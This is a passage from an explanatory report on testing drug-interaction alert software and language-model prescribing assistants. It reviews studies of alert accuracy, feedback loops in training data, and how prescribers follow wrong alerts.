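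The developer, AESOP, was closely involved in this research. It is listed among the authors' affiliations in the 2025 study, which had no control group and did not measure effects on patients' health. In the 2021 study, two pharmacists judged only 2.2% of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate. Both were co-authors affiliated with AESOP. The counts of alerts and clicks may well be accurate, but reviewers with no tie to the product would need to confirm that doctors were almost always wrong to dismiss its alerts.

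### MedAware and the errors that nobody reviewed

MedAware, an Israeli system, flags outliers among drug orders. *Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events* (2019) reports a 16-month evaluation on one hospital ward, where MedAware ran on top of an older rule-based checker and raised alerts on 0.4% of orders. Ward staff judged 85% of the alerts clinically valid and 80% useful, and 43% led to changes in later orders. MedAware raised 60% of its alerts after staff had dispensed the drug, because the patient's condition had changed. A checker that runs only when the doctor signs the order would miss these problems.

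These are good results for the alerts that appeared, but they don't show how many errors MedAware missed, because the staff assessed only its alerts. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* reports 282 alerts on 78,017 prescriptions. About 240 of the alerts (85%) were valid. If one in 1,000 of the 77,735 prescriptions without an alert contained an error, MedAware caught about 75% of all errors. If one in 100 did, it caught about 24%.

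*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a later account of the hospital's experience, states that MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the older checker and that its alerts were five times more clinically relevant. If that means the share of relevant alerts was five times as high, MedAware displayed only about a twentieth as many relevant alerts in total. Many of the older checker's alerts may have been repeats, and doctors may have ignored most of them. Still, a hospital that replaced its old checker because of the lower alert rate could lose many correct warnings.

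The two kinds of system find different errors. *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020) applied MedAware to outpatient records from two US medical centres. The existing checker would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts, and reviewers judged 79.7% of a random sample of 300 alerts clinically valid. This supports using MedAware in addition to the existing checker.

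It is harder to learn why a particular alert appeared. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* notes that the ward evaluation gave no details of the learning process, probably for commercial reasons. Without those details, a hospital can't tell whether an alert reflects a medical danger or a local habit in the training data.

### Do recommenders trained on past care overprescribe?

Medication recommenders propose a patient's whole set of drugs. Researchers usually train them on hospital records and score them by how closely their proposals match what doctors prescribed. Li, Pan and Qi (2026), in *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization*, still use recorded prescriptions as the right answer and treat how often a drug and a diagnosis occur together as evidence for the drug. They add a penalty that can discourage combinations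 on an interaction list, but it has no effect on an unnecessary drug that interacts with nothing.

The evidence that such training causes overprescribing is weaker than one might expect. In *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*, Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared models that recommend drugs, using records of intensive-care patients whose doctors had prescribed an average of 22.9 drugs. GPT-4, a general language model since replaced by much stronger ones, had no specific training on these records and proposed about 86 drugs. The ten models trained on them averaged between 16 and 29, and six of them proposed fewer than the doctors had. Training on past care therefore brought the number of drugs close to what the doctors had prescribed, though the patients may not have needed all of those drugs.

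When a model is scored on its overlap with doctors' prescriptions, its score also falls if it avoids a dangerous pair that the doctor prescribed. In *From Scores to Safe Sets*, Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) used a trained model that proposed about 27 drugs per patient, typically with dozens of interacting pairs among them. The interaction list came from TWOSIDES, so many of these pairs may be harmless. When the researchers set a stricter limit on interactions, the overlap fell from 0.421 to 0.403 under their best method. Some of that drop may reflect useful drugs that the limit excluded.

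A recommender may also lead doctors to order more. In a randomised study summarised by Stanford Health Care, 34 physicians treating simulated emergency patients placed 17.1 orders per case with a recommender and 15.8 without it. These figures include every kind of order, including tests, and some of the extra orders may have been appropriate.

Atlas of Science's *OrderRex*, an account of an earlier Stanford recommender, asks whether common practice is "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob". One possible remedy is to learn only from the best doctors, but Stanford's Scope blog reports that recommendations learned from expert doctors' patients differed little from those learned from all doctors' patients. Individual mistakes therefore seem to average out, but neither approach protects against a mistake that experts make too.

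### What clinicians do with a biased prediction

Doctors are supposed to stop a wrong association before it affects treatment. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how well they do this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

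Each participant saw two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the model was systematically biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one such model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw explanatory heatmaps, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For the age-biased model, the heatmaps highlighted signs such as low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia.

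| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Participants' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped a little or not at all. Either way, participants did clearly worse than they had without AI.

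The biased predictions did about four times as much harm as the standard ones did good. If these effects held in practice, clinicians shown no explanations would do worse with the model than without it once about 20% of its predictions were biased in this way. This threshold is rough because clinicians might become more suspicious of a model that was wrong so often.

Jabbour and colleagues studied diagnosis, not drug alerts, and their participants had no real patient to examine or question. A wrong diagnosis can still lead to a wrong prescription, such as an antibiotic for a patient whose breathlessness comes from heart failure. Experiments with wrong medication alerts test responses to prescribing advice more directly.

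### When accepted advice becomes training data

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines a model feedback loop as a process in which training data depend on decisions people made because of earlier predictions. The loop can be self-fulfilling. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the clinical team may make decisions that increase the risk of death, and if the patient dies, the death becomes training data for the next model.

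The drugs in the invented example show how this could happen with prescriptions. At first, 600 of the 2,000 prescriptions for drug A also contain drug B, and 100 contain the better drug C. Suppose the software flags every prescription of A with C, doctors respond to 40% of these alerts by switching to B, and the developers retrain the model each year on a similar group of patients:

| Training data | A with B | Q for B | A with C | Q for C |
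|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 600 | 3.0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| After one year of alerts | 640 | 3.2 | 60 | 0.3 |
| After two years | 664 | 3.3 | 36 | 0.2 |

The data seem to support the alert more strongly each year because doctors' acceptance of the alert has become evidence for it, even though nobody has learned anything new about the drugs.

Parts of this loop already exist. Liu and colleagues say that if a doctor rejects MedGuard's suggested diagnoses and enters another, the entry can inform later recommendations. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* used 9,213 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a Taiwanese hospital to develop a new model. Reusing such records can improve the software, for example if it learns from surgeons' corrections that colchicine isn't always prescribed for gout. It can also make the software worse if the model learns to suppress correct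 alerts because tired doctors used to dismiss them.

The evidence for the individual links is uneven:

| Link | Documented in real care | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Past prescriptions to a false association | Yes: insulin and high blood pressure | |
| False association to a wrong alert | Yes: suggestions of gout and reflux | |
| Bad habit to a wrong silence | | From the way Q works, and from experts' disagreement with some approvals |
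| Wrong advice to a clinician's acceptance | Doctors accept many suggestions, but nobody checked which were wrong | From the simulated cases of respiratory failure |
| Acceptance to a changed order or record | Yes, but without any measure of harm to patients | |
| Changed record to new training data | Yes: researchers reuse records of alerts | |
| New training data to a stronger false association | | From theory and invented examples like the one above |

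A hospital can make the last link less likely by marking every diagnosis or order that came from an accepted suggestion. Developers could leave those entries out when they retrain the model, or compare versions trained with and without them. If a pair's Q rises only when the marked entries are included, the software's own advice is the likely cause. Reviewers could also check a sample of the marked diagnoses against patients' notes to see how often doctors had accepted a false one.

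## How to test a language model as an interaction checker

A hospital has to ask a language model each question more than once, because the model generates a new answer each time, whereas a rule-based checker displays the same alert whenever its conditions are met. The model's answers usually include advice on what to do, so the hospital has to test that advice as well as the warning.

### Answering from training and answering from a reference

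Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. When a doctor asks one whether trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is safe with warfarin, it composes an answer word by word from patterns it learned in training instead of looking up the pair. The answer will probably be right because many articles discuss this pair. If few articles discuss a pair, or the guidance has changed since training, the answer may sound just as confident but be based on information about similar drugs or outdated advice.

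With retrieval, software first searches a drug reference and gives the model the passages that best match the question. The model then answers using those passages and what it learned in training. Editors can update the reference without retraining the model. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) split each drug's entry into four sections, including one on interactions, and retrieved 50 passages at a time.

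Retrieval helps most when the model lacks a fact. Between July and October 2026, *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as when the government subsidises a drug. Each model answered with and without the text of the relevant rule. In 86% of the 791 failures, the model was wrong without the rule and right with it. This is a best case for retrieval, because the models received exactly the right passage.

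Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, found a very different pattern. They gave the coded records of 277 English patients, but no drug reference, to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model released in August 2025. Of the model's 178 failures, only 25 were factual, and the other 153 came from misjudging the patient's situation or how care works in practice. The results probably differ because Epstein asked for a rule, while Normand and colleagues asked what to change in a patient's treatment. A drug reference can supply a missing rule, but it can't show whether a frail patient still wants preventive drugs.

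### The errors to look for

Both ways of answering can produce the same five errors, for different reasons:

| Error | Likely cause without retrieval | Likely cause with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Invented interaction | The model confuses two drugs or their ingredients | The model applies a passage about one drug to another |
| Missed interaction | Few training documents mention the pair | The search doesn't find the right passage |
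| Wrong severity | The model repeats the most alarming description it learned | The model treats a case report as strong evidence |
| Sound facts, wrong advice | The model applies a general rule to an unusual patient | The passage doesn't cover this patient's circumstances |
| Unsupported citation | The model makes up a reference | The cited page is real but doesn't support the claim |

Normand and colleagues give examples of two of these. In separate cases, the model said that Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, contained clopidogrel, was a calcium channel blocker and was an opioid. Each mistake could lead to a warning about an interaction that doesn't exist. In another case, the model correctly identified an interaction between methotrexate and an anti-inflammatory painkiller, then advised withholding the methotrexate. The reviewing clinician considered this unsafe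 without specialist advice, because the patient's serious illness could return.

Citations need to be checked separately, especially because they may make doctors more willing to accept an answer. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test of 3,772 drug questions that scores, among other things, whether the cited source supports the answer. Their own system scored highest, at 0.887 out of 1. Two language models did the scoring, so a hospital should still have a pharmacist read a sample of the cited sources.

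### A test protocol

A test should include both single drug pairs and real medication lists, because a model that knows an interaction may still miss it among a dozen other drugs. In the study by Normand and colleagues, the average score fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Real lists also contain entries that look like mistakes. One patient took ramipril as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet for a total dose of 3.75 mg, and the model advised stopping one of them.

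Many of the test cases should contain no dangerous interaction, since otherwise a model that always warns will get a perfect score. Pairs of cases that differ in one fact, such as whether the patient still takes warfarin, are especially useful. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 models on 467 questions. Average accuracy was 63.6% on ordinary cases and 45.1% on cases with a changed fact. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 87.7% to 69.9% and got both versions right in only 48.3% of pairs. Models often kept a warning after the changed fact had removed the reason for it, even when their explanations mentioned the change.

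If the model uses a reference, the test should include some questions that the reference doesn't answer. *FDARxBench* (2026) includes questions that can't be answered from a drug's FDA label, and the correct response is to decline. Models often fail to do this. On five vaccination questions where the Australian guideline makes no recommendation, 82% of the answers in Epstein's test made one anyway.

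Testers should run every case several times. Normand and colleagues ran theirs ten times. The model repeated an initial flag 96.4% of the time, but repeated an initial finding of no problem only 62.9% of the time. A single run would have hidden many false alerts. Testers should also vary the wording, for example by using brand names or changing the order of the drugs. When Epstein rephrased 15 questions for ten models in July 2026, the share of consistent answers ranged from 67% to 93%.

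As with any checker, experts should judge each case before they see the output. The clinician in the study by Normand and colleagues saw the output while reviewing each patient, and agreed with 95.7% of the model's decisions on whether there was a problem. The researchers estimated that a new run of the model would have matched the clinician in only 87.8% of patients, which suggests that seeing the output influenced the clinician.

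The experts then need to grade the advice in stages, because a model can raise a correct alarm for the wrong reason:

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Needed a change in treatment, according to the clinician | 206 |
| Flagged by the model | 206 |
| Flagged, with every problem correctly identified | 121 |
| Flagged, with every problem and the solution correct | 71 |

The first two rows give a sensitivity of 100%. The model correctly found no problem in 59 of the other 71 patients, a specificity of 83.1%. Yet its answer was entirely right for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Most of the mistakes would have done little or no harm, but the clinician judged that 7.5% could cause moderate harm and one could cause severe harm.

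Finally, testers should record the exact model version, not just the product name, along with the date, the settings, the prompt and the edition of any reference. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, tested five models in April 2026 on 100 Chinese prescriptions. The model they call ChatGPT was gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It found 30.3% of the 33 drug interactions, while Qwen 3.5-Plus found 72.7%. The researchers did not score false alerts.

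The hospital should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the reference changes, because a newer version isn't always better. In Epstein's test, Qwen 3.7 Max scored 64.7% in July and its successor, Qwen 3.8 Max, scored 57.4% in September, although the difference could be due to chance. The answer key needs updating too. One of Epstein's answers came from a 2017 review, so Epstein at first marked 19 models wrong for giving the current rule on preventing rheumatic fever. Epstein kept 112 of the 142 questions private so that developers couldn't train models on them, and a hospital can do the same with its test cases.

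### Too few warnings or too many

The choice of model can matter a great deal, as *Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* (2025) found. The study used 500 invented patients who had just had a wisdom tooth removed and were taking various long-term medicines along with an antibiotic, a steroid and a painkiller. Three experienced surgeons agreed on which cases called for a change of treatment. Each model then assessed every case once, without a drug reference.

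DeepSeek-Chat had a sensitivity of 18% and a specificity of 100%. ChatGPT-5 had a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 56.7%. The published percentages imply that 50 of the 500 cases needed action, which gives these counts:

| Model and test date | Dangerous cases flagged | Dangerous cases missed | False alerts | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat, July 2025 | 9 | 41 | 0 | 100% |
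| ChatGPT-5, October 2025 | 49 | 1 | 195 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, October 2025 | 50 | 0 | 261 | 16% |

DeepSeek-Chat had the highest overall accuracy of the five models tested, 91.8%, but software that never warned anyone would have scored 90%. The few warnings DeepSeek-Chat gave all deserved attention. However, a surgeon who took the lack of a warning to mean a combination was safe would make an omission error in most of the dangerous cases.

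ChatGPT-5 creates the opposite risk because four in five of its warnings were false, so surgeons might withhold useful drugs or stop reading the warnings. It was reassuring when it gave no warning. On a ward where only 1% of cases need action, about 2% of its warnings would be correct.

These results come from testing 2025 models on simulated patients who had all had the same operation. But the tendency to warn too much is more general. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 systematic review, found that high sensitivity often came with low specificity.

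Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, saw the same tendency in 101 real intensive-care patients in September 2025. They asked ChatGPT-5 to list only serious interactions, and it listed 726. The curated checker in UpToDate, a clinical reference published by Wolters Kluwer, rated 80 of these as serious and had no entry for 349. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rated as serious.

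Some of the 349 may be real interactions missing from UpToDate, since curated databases differ widely. The 69.8% sensitivity that Ceylan and colleagues report does not help resolve this, because it measures how well ChatGPT-5 told two grades of serious interaction apart, not whether it found them. They also report that 84 of the 101 patients had a serious interaction in UpToDate, which conflicts with their reported median of zero interactions per patient.

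### A retrieval-based assistant and a curated database

ClinicalKey AI, an assistant from the publisher Elsevier, retrieves passages from Elsevier's medical literature before it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compared it with Lexidrug, the Wolters Kluwer database formerly called Lexicomp, on 280 drug pairs. The two products compete, and the paper has no statement about its authors' ties to either company.

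The two agreed on how the drugs interact in over 99% of pairs, but often disagreed on what to do:

| | ClinicalKey AI | Lexidrug |
|---|---|---|
| Advises avoiding the combination | 174 pairs | 110 pairs |
| Advises changing the treatment, such as the dose | 32 pairs | 108 pairs |
| Rates the evidence as high | 85% | 23.5% |
| Names an alternative drug | 278 pairs | 150 pairs |

The disagreement was greatest for cancer drugs that need stomach acid to be absorbed. ClinicalKey AI often advised against combining them with acid reducers, although, as with nilotinib, a lower drug level doesn't always leave the patient worse off.

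The evidence ratings are more worrying. The paper suggests that ClinicalKey AI may treat an article in a respected journal as strong evidence even if it describes only a few patients. A doctor could then see "avoid" and "high evidence" on a warning based on a handful of case reports.

Lexidrug isn't necessarily right where the two differ, and some of the stricter advice may reflect newer research. The comparison also can't show how often ClinicalKey AI reports an interaction that doesn't exist, because all 280 pairs were known to interact. No one checked whether the alternative drugs ClinicalKey AI named were suitable.

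### A healthcare-specific model on a surgical ward

In *Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients*, Sivakumar, Ajeet Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Katana AI, a language model built for healthcare, on the charts of 39 patients taking 293 medicines. They collected the charts between September 2025 and February 2026 and used the British National Formulary as the standard. Katana AI reported 125 interactions, of which 117 (93.6%) were correct, compared with 85.9% for pharmacists. It took 32 seconds per patient, while the pharmacists took almost four minutes.

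The researchers call these percentages accuracy, but they are positive predictive values. They don't show how many interactions each method missed. Three of the researchers had earlier reported a pilot with 19 patients, and its counts show why this matters. The pilot is by Ajeet Singh, Sivakumar and Hennessey, in *Pilot testing of an AI-powered prescribing support tool for identifying drug-drug interactions*:

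| | Interactions reported | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katana AI | 49 | 47 | 96% |
| Pharmacists | 81 | 73 | 90% |
| ChatGPT | 142 | 92 | 65% |

ChatGPT found 92 confirmed interactions, so there were at least that many to find, unless its list contained duplicates. The pharmacists therefore found at most 79% of them, and Katana AI at most 51%. Katana AI missed the most interactions even though it had the best "accuracy". Many of those it missed may have been minor, but the published counts don't separate them by severity.

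The pilot paper declares no funding and no conflicts of interest. Neither abstract names Katana AI's developer, which a hospital would want to know before relying on the results.

### Pharmacist and model together

Ong and colleagues tested whether a model can help a pharmacist. They wrote 40 fictional cases from 16 medical and surgical specialties, with 91 prescribing errors, including wrong doses, allergies and interactions. Six pharmacists took part. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024 and since replaced by much stronger models. It ran without retrieval because adding a reference hadn't improved its results.

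| | Errors correctly identified | Reported problems that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | 52% |
| Model alone | 51% | 35% |
| Pharmacist with model | 61% | 57% |

A later review, *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, states that the model alone did worse than the pharmacists. The model actually identified slightly more errors, but about two-thirds of the problems it reported were not real. The pharmacists seem to have rejected many of these false reports and accepted some correct ones.

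The pharmacists didn't get the full benefit of the model. If they and the model had missed errors independently, and the pharmacists had accepted every correct suggestion, together they would have identified about 74% of the errors. Either the pharmacists rejected some correct suggestions, or they and the model tended to miss the same errors.

The differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the 61% result is promising but doesn't prove that the combination works better. Each pharmacist reviewed seven or eight cases without the model and a different set with it, in random order and at least a day apart. This design reduces the effect of differences in skill between pharmacists, but one set of cases may have been easier than the other, and six pharmacists are too few to average out any such difference.

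The model may also have made pharmacists worse at finding dosing errors. In the study by Ong and colleagues, pharmacists identified 52% of these errors alone and 43% with the model. They may have trusted its wrong advice, but the study compared only final answers, so it can't show whether they checked that advice. A better design would record each pharmacist's answer before and after they see the model's. The study also left out ordinary interaction checkers, so it doesn't show whether a language model adds anything to the software that hospitals already have.

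### Newer models and current products

Early results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all several generations old, wrote treatment plans for intensive-care patients. Depending on the model, 16% to 57% of the plans contained life-threatening advice.

Tests of the latest models on drug interactions are still scarce, so Epstein's questions about clinical rules are the closest guide. Without being shown the rule, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 92.7% and GPT-6 Astra 92.0% in September 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86.1% in October. The margins of error overlap, so these scores don't establish which model is best. The lowest score was 51.5%, for Llama 4 Maverick in July. Even GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 6.6% of the questions wrongly without indicating uncertainty. A hospital can't convert any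 of these figures into a rate of missed interactions or false alerts.

Drug-reference publishers are mostly keeping their curated databases and adding language models to them. Wolters Kluwer (2025) announced in November that it would add Lexidrug's content to its assistant, UpToDate Expert AI, and was working with more than 50 large US health systems. HLTH's *Wolters Kluwer Health Pushes Deeper Into Agentic AI To Tackle Medication Workflows* (2026) describes a second product, Medi-Span Expert AI, which lets other companies' AI tools consult the Medi-Span database. The drug reference epocrates has added an AI assistant to an app that already includes an interaction checker, according to Fierce Healthcare's *epocrates rolls out conversational AI feature to aid clinicians*.

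The older kind of software still raises the alerts in at least one widely used setting. HIT Consultant describes a package for the Epic hospital record system in which Medi-Span screens each order for interactions, while Lexidrug provides information that doctors can look up. If a hospital adds an assistant to a system like this, the alerts and the assistant may conflict. For example, an alert may recommend a different antibiotic while the assistant recommends keeping the original one and adding an INR test. The hospital should therefore test the checker and the assistant on the same orders, and have its pharmacists decide in advance which advice prescribers should follow when the two conflict.

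## How to test whether prescribers follow wrong alerts

Even a well-tested checker will sometimes be wrong, so a hospital also needs to know what its prescribers do when that happens. It can't learn this from ward records, because doctors also overlook dangers when they have no checker.

### The same task with correct, wrong and no advice

The usual method is to give prescribers fictional cases with known answers, accompanied by correct advice, wrong advice or no advice. The cases without advice show how often prescribers make mistakes unaided. Automation bias appears as additional mistakes when the advice is wrong.

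Unless a test also measures how often prescribers make the same mistake without seeing the alert, the alert's effect can look much larger than it is. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the software in 56.9% of the consultations in which it was wrong. In other consultations, where the software's suggestion was hidden, doctors made the same mistake 40.4% of the time. The difference of 16.5 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

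Each participant should work under all three conditions, so that differences in skill between people don't distort the result. Participants should see different cases in each condition, because they can't judge the same case afresh three times. Across the group, each case should appear about equally often in each condition. A random order keeps practice, tiredness and growing suspicion from affecting one condition more than the others. The test has to be a simulation, because no hospital could knowingly display false alerts on real patients' orders.

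### Two rates that overall accuracy hides

Suppose doctors at two hospitals each make 100 decisions. Without advice they get 60 right. The advice is correct in 80 cases, and with it both groups get 78 right:

| Before the advice | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, advice correct | 28 of 32 adopt the advice | 18 of 32 adopt the advice |
| Doctor right, advice wrong | 2 of 12 keep their answer | 12 of 12 keep their answer |
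| Doctor right, advice correct | 48 of 48 stay right | 48 of 48 stay right |
| Doctor wrong, advice wrong | 8 of 8 stay wrong | 8 of 8 stay wrong |
| **Final accuracy** | **78%** | **78%** |

The tool seems equally useful at both hospitals, but doctors at Hospital A follow nearly everything it recommends. If an update made the advice correct only half the time and the doctors behaved as before, their accuracy would fall to about 53% at Hospital A, lower than with no tool. At Hospital B it would be about 71%.

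Two rates capture the difference:

```
adopting correct advice =
    wrong answers corrected after correct advice
    / all wrong answers followed by correct advice

resisting wrong advice =
    right answers kept after wrong advice
    / all right answers followed by wrong advice
```

Researchers call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both and explains that they apply only when the person and the system initially disagree, because otherwise the final answer reveals little about whether the person relied on the system. A high rate of agreement with the system is therefore evidence of neither automation bias nor good judgement.

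To calculate either rate, researchers must record the person's own answer before showing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that this answer also lets researchers calculate the best result that person and tool could have reached together. However, writing an answer down may make people think harder about it, or defend it more stubbornly, than they would on a ward. Interaction alerts partly avoid this problem because a doctor has normally chosen a drug before the alert appears. But when the checker misses an interaction, nothing prompts a second decision, so researchers must compare prescribers who have the checker with prescribers who don't.

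Estimating the resistance rate also requires a large experiment, because only 12 of the 100 decisions at each hospital count towards it. Estimating it to within about 10 percentage points would take roughly 96 such decisions, or 800 decisions in total, and more if some participants are much more trusting than others. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 736 decisions by 46 doctors using a language model, but only 48 counted towards the resistance rate of 64.6% in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

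### Medical students with a drug reference at hand

Lyell and colleagues applied the three conditions to prescribing alerts in a 2017 experiment. The participants were 120 students in the last two years of medical school in Australia, who would soon be prescribing as junior doctors. Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients in a simulated system, which showed a short history and a list of three or eight drugs to order for each. Only one drug on each list was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

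The students had no checker for three patients, and knew this. For another three, the checker displayed an alert only for the dangerous drug. For the remaining three, it displayed no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. The researchers randomly assigned patients to conditions and varied the order.

Students could open a standard Australian drug reference from the order screen or the alert. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check. If an alert and the reference disagreed, they were to believe the reference.

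| | No support | Correct alerts | Wrong support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which students missed the dangerous order | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Scenarios in which students withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped students catch most of the dangers they would otherwise have missed. When the checker was wrong, students did much worse than with no checker, despite the warning and the reference.

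With wrong decision support, the share of dangers that students missed rose from 49.1% to 77.8%, and the share of safe drugs they withheld rose from 7.4% to 64.3%. The paper reports these increases as 28.7% and 56.9%, but they are percentage points. In relative terms, students missed about 1.6 times as many dangers and withheld almost nine times as many safe drugs.

The paper reports 58.8% fewer prescribing errors of all types with correct alerts and 86.6% more with wrong support. These are relative changes in raw counts, but the analysis kept 356 scenarios with wrong support and only 324 without support, after excluding those in which a planned interruption had not occurred. The increase per scenario was probably closer to 70%.

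The students did not record an answer before each alert, so the two reliance rates can only be estimated by comparing conditions. Correct alerts cut missed dangers from 49.1% to 8.3%, which suggests that about 83% of students who would have missed a danger adopted the correct advice. Students ordered the safe drug in 92.6% of scenarios without support but in only 35.7% after a false alert, so about 39% of those who would have been right resisted the wrong advice. These estimates assume that no alert pushed anyone in the opposite direction.

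### How often the students checked

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the prescribing system's logs of every visit to the drug reference to see which students had checked the alerts. They left out the interrupted scenarios because the interruptions had occurred while students were reading the reference.

| Drug and support | Students who opened the drug's page | Errors among those who opened it | Errors among those who didn't |
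|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug, no support | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous drug, correct alert | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Dangerous drug, alert missing | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe drug, false alert | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

(The matching error rates in the last two rows are a coincidence.)

When the checker displayed nothing for the dangerous drug, students opened the drug's page about a third as often as they did with no checker. They missed 77% of the dangers, compared with 47% in the same scenarios without support. If they had opened the page as often as they did without support, and the error rates in the table had stayed the same, they would have missed about 65%. Less frequent checking therefore accounts for perhaps 12 of the 30 extra percentage points. It doesn't explain the rest, because students who didn't open the page still did far worse with wrong support than with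 none. They may have given less thought to a drug that the checker appeared to have cleared.

This calculation is based on the assumption that checking caused the better results, which the experiment can't prove. Careful or knowledgeable students may have been both more likely to check and more likely to get the answer right. Lyell and colleagues consider a causal link very likely, and it is hard to see how else students could have found a danger they didn't know about. But the size of the effect is uncertain.

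Students also spent less time reading the reference when they had a checker. In scenarios where they opened it, reading took up 34% of the task time without support, 26.6% with wrong support and 18.2% with correct alerts. Students who withheld a safe drug after a false alert spent 23.6% of their time reading, compared with 29.7% for those who ordered it. The difference is about ten seconds in a simple scenario of typical length.

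### Why people don't check, and why some err after looking

People tend to save mental effort when a quicker method seems good enough. An alert offers a ready answer, and when no alert appears, that suggests there is nothing to look for. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains that people monitor an automated system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not cure this.

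The reading times fit that account. Students spent roughly 55 seconds on the reference in a simple scenario with three drugs to check, and 63 seconds in a complex one with eight. They seem to have allowed about the same amount of time for checking in both, which left less time for each drug in the complex scenario.

More surprisingly, nearly half the students who opened the right page still made the error. Automation doesn't explain all of this, because even with no checker to mislead them, 35.4% of the students who opened the dangerous drug's page missed the danger. They had to find the relevant warning on the page and connect it with something in the patient's history, which takes skill as well as effort.

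Wrong decision support seems to have made this reading less effective. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing", meaning that people open the right page but give it too little thought to notice that it contradicts the software. The students' reports of mental effort partly support this explanation. Those who missed dangers reported less effort than those who found them, but those who accepted false alerts did not report less effort than those who rejected them.

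Students may follow false alerts for another reason. A student can confirm a danger by finding it in the reference, but to reject a false alert, the student has to conclude that there is no danger. Someone who finds no mention of the problem may suspect that the checker has better information, and leaving the drug out can feel cautious. The instruction to handle any suspected error by not prescribing the drug may have strengthened this tendency. A doctor on a ward could also lower the dose, order a blood test or call a pharmacist.

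### What the student experiment can't separate

When the software was wrong, it always both missed a dangerous drug and raised a false alert, so the false alert may have distracted students from the dangerous drug. Every scenario contained exactly one dangerous order, and a correct alert always identified it. A student who noticed this pattern could have dealt with the false alert and assumed there was nothing else to find. That would still be harm from the software, but it is different from assuming that an order is safe because it has no alert. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two kinds of error. A better experiment would include scenarios with only a missed danger and others with only a false alert.

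This objection is weaker for the false-alert result, because the alert was about the drug that students withheld. That result is therefore the stronger evidence that they followed wrong advice.

Interruptions and complexity made no measurable difference to automation bias:

| Scenario | Dangers missed, no support | Dangers missed, wrong support | Safe drugs withheld, no support | Safe drugs withheld, wrong support |
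|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

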